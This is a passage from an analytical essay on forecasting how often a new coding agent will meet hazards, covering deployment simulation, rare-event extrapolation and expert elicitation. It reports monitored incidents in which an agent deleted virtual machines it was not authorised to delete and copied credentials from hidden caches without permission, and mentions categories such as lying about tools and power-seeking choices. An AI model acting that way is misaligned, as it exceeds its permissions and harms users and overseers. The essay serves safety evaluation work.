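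This is encouraging for the method, because software is easier to correct than a wrong guess about users. It is weaker evidence that old contexts are good enough for Coder 2. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same chat product a few months apart, so their users had little reason to bring very different situations. Even there, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating its system prompts during those weeks. Williams and colleagues, who had sampled from a longer period, conclude that the most recent traffic may be the best to replay.

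### Against simply reusing the old rate

A developer could skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. This takes no extra work, and for GPT-5.4, simulation did not clearly improve on it. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. If simulation were no better than the old rate, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about two times in three (p = 0.66). Based on the published rates, the median error was about 1.5-fold for both methods.

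Simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a persistent bias in their simulation, which mattered most in the many categories whose rates hardly changed. Part of the pattern is also built into the comparison, because the old rate is wrong by exactly as much as the real rate has changed. When the change is close to zero, the old rate is almost perfect, and noise will make even a good simulation less accurate. In the 11 categories that changed most, the old rate had to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

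Eight out of eleven is therefore less useful than it sounds, because before release the developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change, not which ones will. In the published figures, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was more accurate than the old rate in four of those eight.

The scoring rule matters as well. The researchers chose their rule before seeing the outcomes, and for rare events the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

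penalty = real rate × (*q* − 1 − ln *q*), where *q* = forecast / real rate

A forecast of half the real rate has a *q* of 0.5 in every category, but the penalty is a hundred times larger for a behaviour that is a hundred times more common. Three categories therefore dominated the result. Simulation did much worse than the old rate on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. Without fabricated facts, its average would have been better than the old rate's. The researchers had at first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which favoured simulation, and correcting the error moved p from 0.20 to 0.66. The test can't settle which method is better because its result depends so much on one number.

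The same rule would work badly for Coder 2, because hazard B is rarer than hazard A but much more harmful. Coder 2's developer should weight each error by severity, or score the errors for all hazards as ratios.

The developer can improve on the raw simulated rates by running both agents in the simulator and multiplying Coder 1's real rate by the simulated change. Any distortion that affects both agents equally then cancels. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4. Multiplying the old real rate of 17.8 by 25.1/14.3 gives 31, which is closer to the actual 39 than either the raw forecast or the old rate. Over the nine types of disallowed content with published figures for both models, this method has a median error of about 1.25-fold, compared with 1.5 for the raw forecasts and 1.4 for the old rates. Nine categories examined in hindsight are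 weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. OpenAI later took a similar approach in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report that accompanied the model in July 2026, where it predicted changes by comparing one simulation with another.

### Replaying an agent's work

A chat response needs only text, but an agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls on files and servers that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' outputs.

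They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. On its own, the tool simulator was unconvincing. Four additions made it more realistic:

- The record of the original task, so that a repeated tool call gets the same result, including any error.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands for real if they need no network.
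- A searchable collection of past tool calls and the replies to them.
- Read-only access to network services.

The researchers note that agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make the agent look safer than it is.

To measure realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four additions and 49.5% with all of them, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that one judge could not tell the difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that the simulated agent misbehaves at the right rate. As a more direct check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the error bars.

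Since then, OpenAI has used the method on each new agent. For GPT-5.5, it graded the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The rate at level 3, the second highest, was 0.01% for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. In a sample of 120,000 tasks, that is about 12 cases for each model, so a real 50% increase could easily go unnoticed.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a similar scale that is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation forecast more level-3 actions than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the agent. This is the best published evidence that the method works for agents. The monitoring also caught failures much like those that worry Coder 2's developer. In one case,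 the agent couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had authorised it to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others. In another, it searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to a different machine without permission. More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

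The promise that anyone can check the forecasts later has been harder to keep. By the time OpenAI had real ChatGPT rates for GPT-5.5, it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with its earlier forecasts. It says it will prioritize making such checks possible in future. Coder 2's developer could avoid the problem by keeping a working copy of the graders and the simulator from the day it freezes the forecast.

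### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Replaying traffic cannot measure something that never happens in the replay. OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the contexts where failures are more likely and then correcting for the oversampling, the same idea as an importance weight in training.

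In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead extrapolate from near misses. Their central quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour on one try. "Elicitation" here means drawing behaviour out of a model, not questioning experts. A prompt that looks safe after one response may still produce the behaviour once in a thousand tries, and that small probability is informative long before the first failure.

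Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, *p*, for every prompt in a test set and convert it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extend the line to shares too small to appear in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies this method. For many distributions, the far tail approaches one of a few standard shapes, and the relationship is linear when that shape is the Gumbel.

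Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The ten riskiest range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, and this hypothetical table represents them with the two ends of that range.

| Size of the group of prompts | Elicitation probability of its riskiest prompt (invented) | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01%, measured | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1%, measured | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.56%, forecast | 5.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.1%, forecast | 3.9 |

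Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75, so the developer can extrapolate to more prompts than it tested. No tested prompt produced the behaviour more than once in 1,000 tries, but the developer would expect the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to produce it about once in 50.

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined probability as well as the highest probability for any single prompt.

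Their main experiment tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst prompt among as many as 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low in 72%. The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were much closer, with an average error of five percentage points, when the model answered multiple-choice questions offering two actions, one of them power-seeking or self-preserving.

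A developer could apply this to hazard B by replaying a sample of Coder 1's tasks many times each and estimating how often Coder 2 submits an irreversible command in each. This would be expensive, since replaying 1,000 tasks 100 times each means running 100,000 simulated tasks, or about four million tool calls. The developer could stop early on tasks that look safe, because only the riskiest tasks affect the line. The result would depend heavily on which ten tasks happened to score highest.

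The method assumes that test prompts and deployed prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to more prompts, not to different kinds of prompts, and they acknowledge that people may use a more capable model in new settings.

### The contexts stay the same

Deployment simulation has the same limit. Its formula takes the likelihood of misbehaviour in each context from the new model, but the frequency of each context from the old traffic. A context that never occurred in the old traffic therefore has a frequency of zero in the formula, however often it will occur after release.

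Part of an agent's encounter rate depends on what the agent itself does. If Coder 2 opens more files than Coder 1 did for the same request, the simulated tools will return more credentials, and the developer can count them. Replaying can therefore measure how the new agent's behavior changes the encounter rate. But it holds users' decisions fixed, including which tasks they hand over, which systems they connect and which commands they approve in advance.

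Suppose 10% of Coder 1's tasks were connected to live systems, but users trust Coder 2 more and connect it in 30% of its tasks. In the earlier example of elaboration, those shares gave rates for hazard B of 8.7 and 20.1 per 1,000 tasks. The simulation would forecast 8.7, which is too low by a factor of 2.3, even if it measured the rates in connected and unconnected tasks perfectly. Replaying more of Coder 1's tasks would make the developer more confident in the forecast without correcting it.

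In chat, outdated contexts make the estimates only somewhat less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average error was 2.44-fold, against 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent traffic. This is useful for outside auditors, who have no access to private logs. But WildChat and today's ChatGPT traffic both consist of people typing to a chatbot, and giving an agent access to a production database is a much bigger change. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can reach. They add that oversampling would not help if old conversations never bring out the risks that come with a new ability.

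The tool simulator is also least reliable where Coder 2 differs most from Coder 1. The record of the original task becomes less useful as Coder 2 departs from Coder 1's path, and a collection of Coder 1's tool calls contains no replies from a service that Coder 1 could not use.

OpenAI partly addresses this problem by including contexts from the new model. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it replayed employees' tasks from both the old model and a nearly finished version of the new one. Coder 2's developer could do the same during its staged internal use, but the tasks would come from its staff rather than its customers. For the same reason, OpenAI cautions that its own results do not directly measure risk outside the company.

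If the developer knows the new mix of tasks, it can correct the forecast by reweighting the rates for connected and unconnected tasks. But Coder 1's logs give only the 10% share, so somebody has to estimate the 30% until early counts from Coder 2 arrive.

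## Can experts be calibrated about an agent that nobody has used?

Anyone who says that users will connect Coder 2 to live systems in 30% of its tasks is estimating something nobody has been able to observe. All the elicitation methods assume that experts can make such estimates reasonably well with a good procedure. Cooke's classical model assumes that an expert whose ranges fitted the known answers about Coder 1 will also give ranges that fit Coder 2. SHELF, Delphi and IDEA assume that discussion improves estimates of future events, as it seems to improve estimates of facts already recorded.

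*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety analysis, describes a dispute over Cooke's version of the assumption. Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that seed questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little but gives suitably wide ranges can outscore an overconfident person who knows a lot, and they saw no reason why the higher scorer should do better on the real question. Cooke replied that his weights are meant to reward calibration, not accuracy, and that he saw no reason why calibration would not carry over from the seed questions to the real one.

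Each side leaves the other to prove its case. Cooke seems right about bad experts, since Owen's ranges for Coder 1 were far too narrow and nothing about a new agent would make him widen them. But good experts are a harder case. Suppose Ruth's 90% ranges for Coder 1's rates run from a third of her median to three times her median, and contain the truth exactly 90% of the time. Suppose also that the change from one agent to the next moves a rate by a factor of up to 4, in either direction, in 90% of cases. (Both numbers are invented.) If both errors are lognormal and independent, their standard deviations on the logarithmic scale combine like this:

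error about Coder 1 = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67

change between agents = ln 4 / 1.645 = 0.84

error about Coder 2 = √(0.67² + 0.84²) = 1.07

If Ruth keeps giving ranges of a factor of 3 either way, they will contain Coder 2's true rates only 69% of the time. She would need a factor of about 6 to get back to 90%. We can't tell from her perfect record whether she would widen her ranges enough, because none of those seed questions involved a change of agent. Seed questions about Coder 2's staged internal use do involve a change of agent, but the users are the company's own staff.

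The group methods have a similar gap in their evidence. Rae and Alexander note that researchers have mostly tested elicitation techniques on questions that were not forecasts, so anyone who uses the techniques for forecasting has to assume that the benefit carries over.

### Forecasts about AI

Most scored forecasts about AI concern what models can do. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The panelists seem to have taken the work seriously. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

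In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

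The miss is smaller than it looks. As one reader commented under the institute's article, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. When the institute asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. If the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question was about the best of many models, which makes such a score more likely. The benchmark's problems also change, so later scores may be lower, although the institute says the answer to its question can no longer fall below 33%.

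Half of all results should be above the median, so one such result is also not evidence of bad calibration. It is more concerning that the errors are in the same direction. The institute had already reported that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A single wrong belief about the pace of AI would explain all these errors, so they are not independent, but a panel on Coder 2 could share such a belief.

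Adding superforecasters to the panel might not help. The institute found that they and the experts gave similar forecasts on most questions, and that when they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. For the capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030, the median expert predicted 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster 86, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a later survey, however, superforecasters expected AI to overtake top human forecasters sooner than any other group did, according to the institute's summary. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that summary, though Good Judgment manages the pool of superforecasters and has an interest in the answer.

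### From capability to encounter rates

Experts who underestimate what an agent can do will probably also underestimate how often it meets hazards. Stronger agents came across more of the planted hazards in Lia and Dipta's tests, and users may also give a better agent more access. In the earlier example, Coder 2 met hazard B in 60 of every 1,000 tasks connected to live systems and in 3 of every 1,000 other tasks. If experts think Coder 2 is mediocre and expect users to connect it in 15% of tasks, they will estimate a rate of 11.6 per 1,000 tasks. If users actually connect it in 30%, the true rate is 20.1 per 1,000, about 1.7 times the estimate. This pattern may not always hold, because a more capable agent may also be more careful.

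However, Coder 2's developer can avoid much of this error. The institute's panelists had to predict the scores of models that did not exist yet, whereas Coder 2 exists and the company can show its experts how well it performs. The experts still have to predict how users will respond to an agent that good, and the benchmark forecasts provide almost no evidence about that. The panel's third survey covered AI adoption, and its results will be more relevant to Coder 2 as outcomes arrive.

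### Judging events that have not happened

Rae and Alexander are sceptical about expert estimates of major accidents. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters were only slightly better than laypeople at judging the kinds of risks of death they dealt with at work. Even that advantage disappears when nobody knows the answer until after the estimate. Experts have too few comparable cases to learn from, and the cases they remember can mislead them. They also tend to give narrower ranges than laypeople without being more accurate.

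Lack of feedback makes this worse, because people don't become good at a task if they never find out how they did. Rae and Alexander point out that the failure rates required by some safety standards are too low for anyone to demonstrate. Lack of feedback is therefore a strong objection to asking experts how often Coder 2 will destroy a customer's only copy of a database, but a much weaker objection to asking them for encounter rates. At 12 per 1,000, a sample of 20,000 tasks contains about 240 encounters with hazard B, so experts could learn within weeks how wrong they were, and then try again with the next agent.

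Rae and Alexander make an exception for causes that experts understand well. They contrast predicting how a given level of carbon emissions will affect global temperature with predicting how governments will respond to climate change. An encounter rate involves both kinds of prediction. An engineer who knows that Coder 2 searches twice as many folders can work out roughly how that affects the encounter rate for hazard A, but she has no comparable theory of when a customer will stop approving commands one by one. The company can also measure the agent's behaviour by replaying old tasks, so it needs experts most for predicting customers' behaviour, where Rae and Alexander would trust them least.

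They would prefer analysts to stop treating expert judgement as a measurement and use it to describe risks and the evidence for them. That advice is sensible for a report to a regulator, but Coder 2's developer has to choose some training share for hazard B, and refusing to estimate the rate will not make that choice better informed.

### Pipe breaks in nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used experts to estimate the frequency of events rarer than any in Coder 1's logs. These events were loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a reactor's cooling system leaks faster than the normal supply can replace the coolant. Small ones have happened, but large ones have not. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how the NRC started with 55 names, approached 25 people and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of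 relevant experience. The experts agreed on how to break the problem down, worked on their answers at home and then each had a private day-long interview. They could revise their answers after a group meeting.

The specialists and some of the organisers first practised on questions about the number and health of older American men. Their 90% ranges contained the true value 82% of the time for a simple population count, but only 61% to 72% of the time for rates of illness. The subject was unfamiliar, so the exercise tested how they set ranges rather than what they knew about pipes, but the specialists' long experience in engineering had clearly not taught them to give wide enough ranges.

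For small breaks, NRC could compare the panel's averages with reported events.

| Small breaks per 10,000 reactor-years | Panel's mean estimate | Reported events |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Pressurised-water reactors, steam generator tubes | 37 | 32 |
| Pressurised-water reactors, all other parts | 19 | 4 |

The close agreement in the top two rows is weak evidence of skill, because many of the specialists started from the operating record and adjusted it. In the bottom row, the panel went well above the record because it expected a kind of corrosion cracking to cause more failures. Counts from later years, unlike the past record, could show whether the panel was right.

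The larger the break, the less the specialists agreed on its rate. For small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the highest median was eight times the lowest. For the largest breaks, the ratio was about ten million. One specialist accounted for much of that spread, but the other medians still differed by a factor of 4,000. The specialists disagreed this much about rates even though they had mostly agreed on which mechanisms cause breaks.

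With answers this far apart, the result depends heavily on the pooling rule. NRC used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. Using the arithmetic mean instead raised some results by up to a hundredfold, whereas NRC's chosen correction for overconfidence changed the means by a factor of two at most. If nine experts say 1 and the tenth says 100, the geometric mean is 1.6 and the arithmetic mean is 10.9. The geometric mean stays close to the majority's answer, so the one expert who may have noticed something has little effect on it. Cooke's linear pool, with equal weights, has the same mean as arithmetic averaging, so a developer who switches between it and the geometric mean could change its estimate far more than by replacing an expert. NRC declined to recommend one set of results for every purpose.

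Hazards A and B are more like small breaks than large ones, because Coder 1's logs contain many examples of both hazards. But the nuclear panel had an easier task in one important way. NRC told its specialists to assume that plants would keep operating much as before, and it excluded changes, such as large increases in power, that might make past experience a poor guide. The change from Coder 1 to Coder 2 might likewise make Coder 1's logs a poor guide.

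An earlier nuclear study, from 1975, is closer to the case of a new agent. The industry then had less than 200 reactor-years of experience, and NRC later explained that the analysts based their pipe-break rates mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines. The 2008 panel's estimates were generally much lower. Nobody can say exactly how wrong the 1975 rates were, because the 2008 estimates are also partly judgement, but using data from a different system evidently left room for large errors.

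Jackson and colleagues think the nuclear comparison is also limited because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, while an AI system in an open-ended setting can fail in ways nobody has listed. This matters less for a target question about one defined hazard than for an estimate of total risk, because a panel can be well calibrated on the hazards it considers and still miss another.

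### Who has seen what

Rae and Alexander distinguish people whose status gives their opinions extra weight from people who forecast accurately. They describe three advantages that might put someone in both groups: information that others lack, an understanding of causes, and general forecasting skill. For Coder 2, different people have these advantages.

| Possible expert | What they have seen | What they have not seen | A question that suits them |
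|---|---|---|---|
| Agent engineers | Coder 2's design and test runs | How most customers set up their systems | How often will it submit a deleting command in a connected task? |
| Security responders | Incidents and near misses | The tasks in which nothing went wrong | Which routes to the hazard has everyone forgotten? |
| Operators at customer firms | Their own permissions, databases and plans | Other firms, and Coder 2 itself | In what share of your tasks will you connect it to live systems? |
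| Forecasters | How quickly other technologies changed | Everything above, unless somebody briefs them | How wide should the range be? |

A panel made up only of engineers would be guessing about customers, though engineers are the obvious choice and usually the easiest to recruit. In the nuclear study, NRC similarly asked the 12 specialists how safety culture would affect future breaks, although none of them was an expert on it. Most expected little change on average, but several thought a bad culture at a single plant could multiply its rate of breaks by ten or more. Coder 2's engineers would also be answering outside their expertise if the company asked them how carefully customers' staff will approve commands.

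Operators at customer firms can answer that question much better, though each knows only one firm. Coder 2's developer should treat their answers as a survey and weight each firm by its expected number of tasks. Security responders are likely to remember dramatic cases, so they are better at finding gaps in a definition than at estimating a rate. The NRC let its specialists choose which questions they were qualified to answer, and several answered for only one type of reactor. The developer could do the same if everyone first gets a chance to criticise how it has split up the problem.

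Using the developer's own staff as experts creates a conflict of interest. A high estimate for hazard B might delay the release, so an engineer with a deadline has a reason to estimate low. A safety team member who wants more staff has a reason to give a higher number. NRC warned its specialists that what an employer would find acceptable can influence an answer. It also warned them about wishful thinking, as when a manager underestimates the risk of a hazardous activity, but called this relatively uncommon. It cited no measurements for that claim, and an AI company about to release an agent should not rely on it.

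NRC protected against bias mainly by choosing a varied panel. It included people from reactor vendors, consultants who worked mainly for the regulator, researchers who had worked for the industry and two members from European regulatory bodies. NRC also made each specialist's answers public. Coder 2's developer could pool the estimates of its staff and its outside experts separately and report both results. The staff know more about the agent, so a gap between the two results would not prove bias. But if the staff's estimates were too low release after release, the company could measure the bias and correct for it.

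### A test over several releases

Nobody has published the data that would settle the dispute about carry-over, but a developer that releases agents regularly could collect it. Before each release it would:

1. Fix the target questions about the new agent, the seed questions about its predecessor and the detector that will count the answers.
2. Collect each expert's ranges privately, then again after a discussion.
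3. Calculate the pooled distributions under several rules, along with a simple forecast based on the predecessor's rate.
4. Deposit everything with an outside body that will not open it until the counts are in.
5. Count the encounters in the agent's first 90 days and score every forecast.

Sealing the answers stops anyone from afterwards dropping an expert whose answers were embarrassing or choosing the pooling rule. Counting events in logs also avoids arguments about what a question meant. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first panel report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing it, after a reader found an error in how the institute had treated the framing of one question.

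The seed scores would show how well each expert judges a known agent, and the target scores how well she judges a new one. If the two agree, Cooke is right about carry-over and performance weights are justified. If everyone's ranges contain the truth 90% of the time on the seeds but 69% on the targets, as in Ruth's example, the ranking of experts may still be useful, and the company should widen all their ranges. If the best experts on the seeds are no better than anyone else on the targets, Bolger and Rowe are right and equal weights are safer. Comparing the answers from before and after the discussion would also test the assumption behind the group methods.

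It would take more releases than one might expect. Like seed questions drawn from a single month's logs, ten hazards in one release are not ten independent tests. Suppose the company scores ten hazards in each of six releases, and errors within a release have a correlation of 0.5. The 60 answers are then worth roughly

60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11

independent ones. That is about as many as in one ordinary set of seed questions, and Cooke's simulated overconfident expert passed a set of ten almost half the time. Additional releases would help far more than additional hazards. OpenAI's simulation study covered four releases in about seven months, so a company working at that pace could complete six in about a year. Several developers using the same definitions could get there sooner.

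Some of the releases would also have to give the agent new kinds of access. The panel could look excellent on six minor updates simply because the rates hardly changed.

The estimates can also change the outcome. If the panel predicts a high rate for hazard B, the company may respond by training the agent to avoid irreversible commands or by switching off database access by default. The rate would then fall, and the forecast would look too high even if it was accurate for the agent as originally planned. To reduce this problem, the target question can specify the planned training and default permissions, and the company can record any later change and score the affected hazards separately.

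## How far should the previous agent's rate anchor the estimate?

Most of Coder 2's experts will know roughly how often Coder 1 met each hazard, and that number will influence their estimates. People call this influence anchoring, but the word has two meanings. Psychologists use it for a bias that even a worthless number can cause, and that SHELF's order of questions is meant to reduce. Forecasters recommend anchoring on a base rate, which is how often something has happened before. An expert who follows this advice and one who suffers from the bias will both give an answer near Coder 1's rate, so we can't tell from the answer alone which of them reasoned well.

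Anchoring is a bias only when experts adjust too little from the earlier figure. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) defines it more broadly, as deriving assessments by adjusting previous ones, which would make an engineer biased for sensibly starting from last year's failure rate.

### The pull of a first number

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got the number 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. A 55-point difference in an irrelevant number shifted the median estimate by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

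The company might separately count the part of hazard B that involves production systems. Suppose that Coder 1 met it in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and that an expert who had never seen this figure would estimate 7 per 1,000 for Coder 2. If a pull of that size moves her estimate about a third of the way towards the old rate on a logarithmic scale, she will say 4.6 per 1,000.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for publication bias. Random numbers had a weaker effect, or none, but a predecessor's rate is likely to have more influence because experts have good reason to take it seriously.

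Expertise may reduce anchoring. In *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, 567 participants made estimates in a perceptual task, and those who had been trained as experts anchored less. Whether the anchor was relevant made no difference in either experiment. But a short course in a perceptual task is not much like a career in security, and earlier studies had found experts less anchored than novices, equally anchored, or more anchored. For legal decisions, a summary from Palo Alto University, *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, reports an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise matters. Coder 2's developer should therefore assume that its experts are susceptible to anchoring.

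Anchoring also makes ranges too narrow. An expert who finds her 95% quantile by adjusting upwards from her best guess will probably set it too low. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%.

Asking for odds has the opposite effect. In one of their experiments, a group gave 10% or 90% quantiles for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and a second group judged the odds that those values were too high. Events that the first group gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group gave events an average chance of 34%, and they happened 26% of the time. So it is worth asking Coder 2's experts for both a 95% quantile and the probability that the new rate is more than five times the old one. If the two answers conflict, the truth probably lies between them.

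### How much weight the old rate deserves

People can also ignore a base rate that they should use. Tversky and Kahneman describe participants who judged whether a man was an engineer or a lawyer. With no description of him, people who knew that 70% of his group were engineers gave a 70% chance that he was one. After reading an uninformative description, they said 50%, and so did people who had been told that only 30% were engineers. A panel that reads forty pages about Coder 2's design could ignore Coder 1's rate in the same way.

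The right weight depends on how much rates usually change between agents and how accurate the expert is without the old rate. If both errors are lognormal and independent, and each is a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, the standard formula is:

weight on the old rate = (expert's error)² / ((expert's error)² + (change between agents)²)

Suppose the previous agent's rate is 2 per 1,000 tasks, and an expert who hasn't seen that rate estimates 20 per 1,000 for the new agent. Her estimates are within a factor of 4 of the truth 90% of the time. The logarithm of the combined estimate is a weighted average of the logarithms of the two rates.

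| Size of 90% of changes between agents (invented) | Weight on the old rate | Combined estimate, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5-fold | 92% | 2.4 |
| Up to 4-fold | 50% | 6.3 |
| Up to 10-fold | 27% | 11 |

The developer should nearly ignore an expert's estimate of 20 after a minor update, but move most of the way towards it after a major change in what the agent can reach. The formula works only if the expert arrived at 20 without using the old rate, because otherwise it counts the same evidence twice.

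### When to show it

Elicitation protocols try to limit anchoring but can also introduce it. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of the field, the leading principle in their design has been to minimise cognitive biases. A SHELF facilitator suggests no values at first, but the experts would already have seen Coder 1's counts, the most influential numbers, in their dossier.

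There is a good case for showing experts the old rate first and asking only how Coder 2 will differ. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, analysts set a baseline from historical frequencies and case studies, and experts who have seen those figures estimate how far a language model would raise the risk. The Australian defence department did much the same with the Skua. Showing the old rate can add a lot of information. Ruth's error about Coder 2 combined an error about Coder 1 with the change between agents, so telling her Coder 1's true rate removes the first. A well-calibrated 90% range then narrows from a factor of about 6 either way to a factor of 4.

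The methodology's developers also tested whether an expert would accept a wrong number. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for those three, and sent all twelve to a cybersecurity reviewer, who challenged all three false ones. This is mildly reassuring, but he was one person, and a false figure with a false rationale is probably easier to catch than a figure that was once correct but is now out of date. If a panel starts from an outdated figure, its members will tend to err in the same direction, and pooling their estimates cannot remove that error.

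Delphi and IDEA already collect two rounds of private estimates, so the developer could reveal the old rate between them and see how far each expert moves. If Mei drops from 15 to 4 and explains that she had thought Coder 1 was connected to production far more often than it was, she has learned something. If she can't explain the drop, the facilitator has reason to suspect anchoring on the old rate. She may also move too little because of her own first estimate, since Tversky and Kahneman found that people also anchor on numbers they produce themselves.

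Supporters of Cooke's model have a reason to withhold the old rate for longer, because it makes a good seed question only while the experts don't know it. Never revealing it also lets the analyst use the weighting formula without counting the evidence twice. But withholding it keeps the best single piece of evidence from the experts who are supposed to interpret it, and some engineers will already know the rate.

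The developer can get most of these benefits through the order of the questions. Each expert estimates Coder 1's rate as a seed question, estimates Coder 2's rate, then sees Coder 1's count and revises. Her first two answers show how much change she expects. If she says 6 for Coder 1 and 18 for Coder 2, she expects the rate to triple, and tripling Coder 1's true rate of 2 gives an estimate of 6 for Coder 2. If she misjudged users in a way that inflated both answers, the error largely cancels in the ratio. Her guess about Coder 1 may still pull her guess about Coder 2 too close to it, but this order adds only one question and seems the best default.

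### How quickly an old rate goes out of date

The nearest public equivalent of a previous agent's record is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, in which 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls appeared to be irreversible actions. The calls were drawn at random from the service customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models. With a sample that large, chance would move the figure by less than 0.02 percentage points.

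The labels are a much bigger source of error. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they checked the labels against internal data where they could. If Claude wrongly flagged one reversible call in 200 as irreversible, those errors alone would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also could not link the calls into sessions or tell whether every action was real. They did not know whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and they believe many apparent data thefts were evaluations.

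Even a perfect label would not give the rate for hazard B, because "irreversible" also covers actions such as emailing a customer. Converting calls to tasks also adds a lot of uncertainty. At Coder 2's invented 40 calls per task, if 0.8% of calls are irreversible, about 275 of every 1,000 tasks include an irreversible action if these calls occur independently, but only 32 do if they come ten at a time. An expert who sees only the 0.8% may guess too low in either case. Tversky and Kahneman found that people underestimate the chance of at least one event among many because they start from the small chance of a single event.

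A different data set, sessions in Claude Code, shows evidence of drift. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time Claude works before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users also chose full auto-approval more often as they gained experience, meaning that they approved no actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

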